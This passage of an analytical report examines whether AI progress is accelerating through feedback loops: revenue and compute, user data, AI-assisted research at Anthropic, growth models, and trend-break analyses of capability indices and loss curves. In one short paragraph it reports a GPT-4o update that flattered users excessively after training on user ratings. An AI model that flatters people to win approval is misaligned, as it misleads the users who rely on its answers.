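Customers have paid for little of the computing power so far. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors, while its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Because investors pay in expectation of future use, AI companies can buy computing power before they have the customers. This shortens the delay between wider use and more computing power, but it also weakens the effect of passing a usability threshold. If investors expected the surge in revenue, they may already have paid for the chips, and will probably spend more only if use exceeds their expectations.

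Renting existing chips on short contracts, as Anthropic did in 2026, is quick but leaves fewer for competitors. Increasing the total supply requires making more chips and building data centres for them, which usually takes a year or more. Training a model then takes months, so the surge in revenue in early 2026 can't have caused a general speed-up in models released that spring. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip supply was growing fast, but its growth had not sped up by mid-2026.

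*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used to train it doubles. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.5 times what it would have been at its late-2025 growth rate. If the company could make its training runs 2.5 times as large, it would gain about 6 points, or five months of progress at the index's recent pace. A one-time jump in use would therefore raise capability once, without permanently speeding up progress.

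For this loop to keep speeding itself up, a 1% increase in computing power has to lead to more than a 1% increase in spending on it. Multiplying computing power by *e* adds 6.5 index points, so each point would have to raise the money available by more than about 15%. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year while the index rose 14 points a year, or about 8% per point. Anthropic's tenfold growth equals about 18% per point, but some of that may be business taken from competitors. Both figures also include growth that came from customers finding new uses for models they already had, rather than from better models. The revenue loop is probably too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

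It can also break for reasons unrelated to AI. Investors may lose patience, and chips or electricity may run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data from users

Users give developers examples of what people want from AI, along with corrections, ratings and records of which answers they kept. Developers can train on this material, and a better model then attracts more users.

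OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022, shows how valuable a little of this data can be. OpenAI took requests that customers had sent to GPT-3 and paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained on this data, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training used only tens of thousands of requests, so a company needs some users to get this benefit, but not hundreds of millions.

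Wider use speeds up progress more when developers can learn from users quickly. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor described retraining its code-completion model using data on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. This was a real improvement, but in a narrow skill where millions of people give a clear yes or no within seconds. A user who asks for a market report, by contrast, may not discover for months that it was wrong.

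Users can also reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Developers may also be unable to use the most valuable data, because businesses commonly sign contracts that forbid training on their material. As a result, the customers who assign the longest and hardest tasks can provide the least training data even if they bring in the most revenue.

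Nobody has published a good estimate of how much faster AI progresses overall because of data from use. Cunningham and colleagues found very few figures even for what AI companies spend on data. They cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, data matters a great deal, but much of it need not come from users. Developers filter text from the web, which seems to bring a one-time gain, and they build practice tasks for training models. AI systems could help design such tasks, which would make progress less dependent on how many people use the product.

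Crossing a usability threshold could give developers a new kind of data. People do not give an agent a six-hour job until it has a fair chance of finishing, so developers see few records of real six-hour jobs before then. Once people start delegating such jobs, those records may accumulate quickly, though developers still have to find out which jobs succeeded.

### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies can automate AI research with only their own staff as users. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code, so agents good enough for ordinary software work can help with research immediately.

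Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. Most of the figures in the table come from *When AI builds itself*, and the last row comes from its later post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Records of who wrote what have gaps |
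| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Researchers' output compared with having no AI, by their own estimate | | 4 times as much in March 2026 | Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Claude models did the rating |

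An Infobae article from October 2026 on Anthropic's share-offering prospectus reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic calls the earlier eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. This fits the idea of a usability threshold, although the amount of code may exaggerate how sharp the change was.

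The 26% figure is the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the AI's role. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

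Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training would not speed up by that much.

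Mythos Preview's judgment is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had models suggest a next step for each. A Claude model that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This selection favored the models, because the researcher had chosen badly each time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

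Estimates of the overall speed-up are much lower than the figures for code. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models sped up the work by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from 5% six months earlier. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's models.

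### Why much faster coding speeds up research less

An engineer who produces code eight times as fast does not finish projects eight times as fast, because the rest of the work still takes time. If a share *f* of the work goes *k* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
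|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

If half the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole would go only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and they have more ideas than they can pursue.

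The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, a researcher who once had time for only one careful version of an idea can build ten rough ones. The extra versions are less valuable than the first but still useful. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in the amount of code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. But a company of such researchers may still move less than twice as fast as before, because they all wait for the same chips.

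### When each improvement makes the next come sooner

A one-time speed-up in research is different from a loop that keeps accelerating. Economists usually describe the loop with an equation that Charles Jones developed for research in general. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Let *R* be research effort, which combines people, AI systems and experiments. Then

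d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort helps. At *λ* = 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice as many improvements, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of *A* is *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, so if effort stays constant and *β* is positive, growth slows as *A* rises.

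AI research automation adds a link from *A* back to *R*, because better algorithms produce better AI researchers. Suppose each 1% rise in *A* raises research effort by *m*%. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λm* − *β*), and it rises over time only if

(*λ*/*β*) × *m* > 1.

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop. If *λ* and *β* are both 1 and *m* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. If *m* is 0.8 instead, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months. Fully automating research therefore doesn't guarantee runaway acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI researchers improve.

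Cunningham and colleagues give rough estimates for this condition. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which suggests that *λ*/*β* is about 1. Multiplying efficiency by *e* should add 6.5 points to ECI, just as multiplying computing power by *e* does. The loop therefore accelerates on its own if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

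One estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now quadruples engineers' output, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. If it only doubles output, the gain is 4.4% per point, so both figures are below 15%.

However, the 15% threshold is very uncertain. It is based on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in effort, *λ*/*β* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out an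 extended and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still produce a clear acceleration in capability, though not a self-sustaining one. At 9% a point, the loop's strength is 0.56, so each 1% improvement from outside sources, such as hiring, leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on. The total approaches 2.3%. Progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, and would stay at that pace as long as the outside inputs kept growing. At 4.4% a point, it would run 1.4 times as fast.

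### Can more research labour replace computing power?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people use now, most of them might spend their time waiting.

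Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose research labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K* start out equally important. A standard formula for research effort is then

*R* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases while computing power stays fixed. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

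| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks a shortage of computing power would not stop an acceleration at the start. Better researchers could choose more promising experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson adds that the largest models have grown faster than companies' stocks of chips, so a company can run fewer full-scale experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. In separate work with Thomas Houlden, he estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automated research would compress more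 than three years of progress into one.

Writers at Epoch AI have been more doubtful. Some improvements show their value only in very large models, so small experiments can miss them or give misleading results. In 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in an Epoch AI essay that past data cannot settle the question and that AI companies should run experiments on it. A company could give some teams more chips and others more researchers, and compare what they achieve. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

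The best-known attempt to estimate *σ* shows why the dispute continues. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how far the companies shifted towards computing power as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When they counted total computing power, *σ* was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, *σ* was about zero, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham, they call these findings inconclusive.

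Later evidence suggests that computing power plays some role. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements therefore deliver their full benefit only when developers also use more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies with more chips every year had little reason to invent methods suited to small models. Those companies might find such methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

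AI agents may also run out of improvements they can find before chips become the limit. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but mostly stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Newer agents may get further, but this result is a reason not to assume that a thousand copies of an agent would achieve as much as a thousand researchers.

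The dispute matters most for what happens after an initial speed-up. If *σ* is 0.5, automation could still double research effort, but after that, progress could only grow about as fast as the supply of chips allowed. If *σ* is 1 or higher, better AI researchers could keep raising research effort for much longer.

### A sudden start or a gradual one

A usability threshold could start the research loop abruptly, because AI's benefit to research would be concentrated in a narrow range of capability. Suppose models gain 12 ECI points without adding to research, because people spend as long correcting them as they save, and then double research effort over the next 4 points. The average gain over all 16 points is 4.4% a point, well below the 15% the loop needs to accelerate on its own. Over the last 4 points the average is 19%, so the loop is strong enough during that stretch.

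Anthropic's estimates suggest a milder version of this. If ECI rose by 7 points every six months, Amodei's figures imply that each point added less than 2% to the speed of research in the half-year before February 2026. A rise from his 15 to 20% speedup to just under a doubling by August would imply at most 8% a point. These are judgments by company staff, made in different ways, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but they suggest that the loop became several times stronger within a year. OpenAI has reported a sudden change in use too, writing in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

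Gradual automation would make the speedup start more smoothly. Suppose research consists of ten equally long steps, and an AI system does each one 100 times faster once it is good enough. By Amdahl's law, research goes about twice as fast when five steps are automated and about nine times as fast when nine are. If models reach the ten thresholds over several years, the speedup is also spread over several years, and the company can move its staff to the steps that still need people.

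The last step is an exception. Automating it takes research from 9 times the original speed to 100 times, because no part of the process has to wait for a person any more. This is the strongest reason to expect a jump at the end of a gradual process, and it resembles the way one weak step holds back a product in O-ring models. But the calculation leaves out computing power. If those speeds describe research labour and the supply of chips is fixed, the size of the jump depends heavily on how easily labour can replace chips (*σ*). Automating the last step raises total research effort by only 10% when *σ* is 0.5, but doubles it when *σ* is 0.8 and more than triples it when *σ* is 1.

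Some sudden accelerations would end quickly, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of training. For example, if code uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress is rapid until the parts AI is good at improving have little room left to improve.

In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters disagreed about which achievement would set off a lasting acceleration in AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports how 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, rated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.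 When asked to assume that AI systems could beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the specialists barely changed theirs. Assuming the same for day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, partly because many already expected it. The survey is too small to give reliable odds, and it took place before coding agents became widely useful.

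Even a self-sustaining research loop might not help most users much at first. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI algorithms, and those are among the easiest to test automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow abilities than across all kinds of work. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while remaining below the usability threshold for jobs where good data is scarce and mistakes take months to appear.

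## Whether measured capability progress has sped up

If wider use or AI research automation makes AI improve faster, measures of capability should show a trend break, a date after which the fitted trend is steeper. Several measures do show one, but the dates differ by measure and company. The earliest break was in 2024, about a year before many programmers found coding agents reliable enough for everyday work. The timing of a break matters as much as its size, because AI assistance cannot have caused a break that came before the assistance was useful.

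### How researchers test for a trend break

A line that is allowed to bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, so a close fit is weak evidence that the trend changed. A stricter test is to fit both lines to only the early scores and compare how well they predict the later ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test in April to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. The researchers compared eight curves for each measure. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is the number of years since the first data point, and the other letters are fitted constants.

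| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A change in both level and slope |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one bend | One trend break, or none |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A slope that rises steadily |
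| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | A slope that keeps rising |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | A slope that grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite progress at a finite date |

For ECI, the researchers fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later models' scores. Then they added one more data point and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

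ECI rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards, so a forecaster who extended the old trend would have been 4 points too low after six months. The change would have been hard to see at first. If each score is typically off by 2 points, the slope between two models released three months apart is typically off by about 11 points a year, which is more than the 8-point increase in the slope. If the models are released a year apart, the typical error falls to about 3 points a year.

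Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures, all but WeirdML. On those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether progress sped up once or was still speeding up.

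The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. The researchers included it because they already knew that reasoning models had turned out to matter. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the first one came out that September.

The three measures that agree are not fully independent either, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. That may be why it shows no acceleration. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone undetected.

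To explain the 2024 acceleration in capability, Epoch AI points to changes that developers made within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. Coding agents cannot explain it, because they were not yet dependable. Capability therefore accelerated because of a new training method, and this probably helped coding agents become reliable enough to use a year later. The feedback claim has the opposite order, with use leading to faster progress.

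### Time horizons since 2024

Growth in METR's time horizon sped up at about the same time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a version of the test with longer tasks, the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. At the faster rate, it doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven.

The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. A company that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50%, it can only double the amount that way.

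The slowdown had not begun by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for METR's update that month, and time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. That is extremely fast, but roughly the same pace as in the previous two years, so time horizons show no sign of a second acceleration after coding agents came into wide use.

A speed-up might not show in METR's measurements if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. This hasn't been tested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. Such a bias would make METR's human completion times for long tasks too short and its time horizons for recent models too low, so growth would have been faster than it looks.

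The models did much worse on the update's tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models are worse at judgment than at coding, but finding out whether their judgment is also improving more slowly would take at least two rounds of the same tasks. Even then, the number of useful designs could stay at zero for years while the designs steadily improved, because a design counts only if it is good enough to use.

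### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

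| Estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The index is Anthropic's own version of ECI, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. The earlier slope would then have been about 15 points a year, and Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress at its former rate in one year.

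METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or other companies' scores may be misleading because those companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which several of them helped to write. At the ends of METR's range for the overall speedup, 1.3 and 3, the same share would give 1.2 and 2.4. If AI accounted for only half of a doubling,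 it would make progress 1.4 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% and have to take the attribution largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work. That independence makes METR's judgment more credible.

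According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration.

Amodei's own estimates suggest that AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration. In February 2026 he reported an overall speed-up from AI of 15 to 20%, which is only a fifth to a quarter of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Research also takes months to reach a released model, so models released that winter depended on work done when AI helped even less. METR accepts that other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

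If progress has run at twice the old rate since October 2025, other factors must have made it about 1.7 times as fast in early 2026, when AI alone made it at most 1.2 times as fast. Had those factors persisted while AI's contribution grew to 1.7, progress would now be almost three times as fast as before. Either the other factors faded just as AI's contribution grew, or the overall speed-up began smaller and increased. dprkay favours the second explanation, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently. A straight line fitted to a few noisy scores could easily hide that difference.

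### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024 and now includes a reply to METR's assessment, offers a simpler explanation. Broken down by company, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they do show one in late 2025, of about the same size. Each company sped up once, roughly twofold. On this account, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply came later to Anthropic.

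This explanation has the advantage of needing only one cause for two similar events. Coding agents cannot explain the break in OpenAI's trend, so if they caused Anthropic's, the similarity between the two still needs explaining. The single-cause explanation also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers, because if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, including its models would make the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller.

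The dates fit this explanation less well. OpenAI's break came with its first reasoning model, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before its break. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic did not scale up this kind of training until later in the year. METR could have checked this because it saw Anthropic's figures for computing power in each stage of training, but the details are not public.

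Anthropic's models were already improving by about 15 points a year before the company benefited from the new method. That is as fast as the industry's best models improved after 2024, assuming that a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on Epoch's. This is a further difficulty, because Anthropic should have been slower without the new method. But it may have been catching up, which is often quicker than leading.

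OpenAI's recent record supports nostalgebraist's doubts about coding agents. Its researchers also now rely heavily on these agents, so AI assistance should have produced a second break there in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's finding that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break around the time OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. This counts against a large effect of AI assistance across the industry. It is weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026, because a change that recent would barely show in either index.

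### One unusually large model

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belongs to a family of larger models than Opus. A larger model can produce a one-off jump in scores, and a trend fitted across the jump will look steeper even if the rate of progress is the same before and after it. The jump would have to be about 13.5 points, or eleven months of ordinary progress, to make a slope of 15 points a year look like 28.5 over twelve months.

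Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and an unchanged slope. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models contradict an unchanged slope, because they keep rising faster than the old one. Adding recent models, including internal ones, raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

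Anthropic's score on the ordinary ECI rose by 10.5 points between Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a rate of 21 points a year. Both models came out before Mythos, which also suggests that the speed-up was not just a jump at Mythos. Measurement error could account for much of the difference between 21 and 15 points a year, so this is only mild evidence that progress had already sped up.

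Mythos still explains part of the change. When dprkay had an AI model refit METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope, the new slope was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. With Mythos left out, the recent slope for the Opus models was almost 35 points a year, steeper than the trend for Mythos itself. The Opus models cannot sustain that pace without soon overtaking the larger models. dprkay suspects that they are catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's output.

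The underlying trend is therefore still faster after accounting for the objection, but at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old rate instead of 1.9. The data are a few scores with wide error bars, and dprkay admits that the apparent bends might be noise.

### OpenAI's delayed pretraining

The steepest reported acceleration is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. The loss was measured for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham got the sevenfold estimate by fitting two straight segments to the data, and other ways of fitting the trend give ratios of roughly 4 to 10.

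The ratio is large mainly because loss had been falling slowly before 2026, by 0.022 a year. If it had been falling by 0.044 a year, which is still slow, the same progress in 2026 would have counted as a 3.5-fold acceleration.

gw's explanation, that OpenAI delivered two years of postponed pretraining work all at once, would account for both the flat years and the drop. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is within weeks of the bend in the fitted line. The model Astra 6.2 followed five or six months later. Since outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, OpenAI had time for another increase in scale.

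The numbers are plausible. Six months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.078, as much as three and a half years at the old rate. If that drop included two years of delayed progress, the rate without the delay would have been about 0.04 a year, less than twice OpenAI's rate while it was struggling.

AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of the drop. If Spud's training run took three or four months, it began by about the end of 2025, when programmers were only starting to trust coding agents. The research behind it came even earlier. OpenAI increased the computing power for its internal coding agents a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026, early enough to have helped Astra 6.2 but not Spud.

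The next improvement is harder to explain by delay alone. A backlog should run out, and loss should then return to a gentler slope. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, which METR left out of its fit. gw's account allows for several increases in scale, so one more improvement does not refute it. If loss were still falling at the same rate a year from now, the explanation would need a very large backlog.

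The measurements could be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison between those models, but the change happened too early to cause a bend in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small. Loss on one company's code could also fall because the company trained on more code like it, without a similar improvement on other text.

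### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's data offer a way to test gw's explanation, because if it is right, a company that never stopped improving its pretraining should show no great rebound. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and METR then added its reading of the curve to the earlier analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the slopes are not directly comparable.

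gw's account roughly predicts this difference between the companies, but it cannot explain why Anthropic sped up at all. AI assistance might be a shared cause, but both companies could equally have bought similar new chips or returned to pretraining after concentrating on reasoning.

The same curve could also help distinguish between the two explanations of Anthropic's capability scores. Reinforcement learning hardly changes loss, so if Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, a late start on reasoning cannot fully explain the scores. A single large model could have caused the faster fall, since bigger models generally predict text better, but loss should then drop once and go back to falling at its earlier rate. Faster research could lower loss on each new model. METR describes the change at Anthropic only as apparent, so the curve is not yet enough to choose between the two explanations.

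### Why loss and benchmark scores disagree

The loss of OpenAI's models barely moved while their benchmark scores climbed. Loss then fell steeply, but the scores did not speed up to match. In a research note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models improve in two ways. A model can get better at predicting text, which lowers its loss. It can also get better at using a long answer to work through a problem step by step, try alternatives and correct itself. This second kind of progress leaves loss almost unchanged but raises scores on tests that let models write as much as they like, as both ECI and METR's index do.

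The second kind can add a lot. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on a capability index with about the same loss. At the industry's post-2024 pace, that gain would take about a year and a half.

The index could therefore rise steadily even if the causes of its rise changed. Suppose better prediction once added 2 points a year and better use of long answers added 12. If they later added 8 and 6, loss would fall much faster, but the index would still rise by 14 points a year.

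The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. It explains the flat loss before 2026 better than it explains the steady scores since then, because the slowdown in one kind of progress has to offset the speed-up in the other almost exactly. That would be a strange coincidence unless the two compete for the same researchers and chips, so that a company that returns to pretraining has fewer of both for everything else. Alternatively, the index may lag because developers need months of further training to make full use of a stronger base model.

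Either way, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has recovered, but it does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

### Counting discoveries instead of test scores

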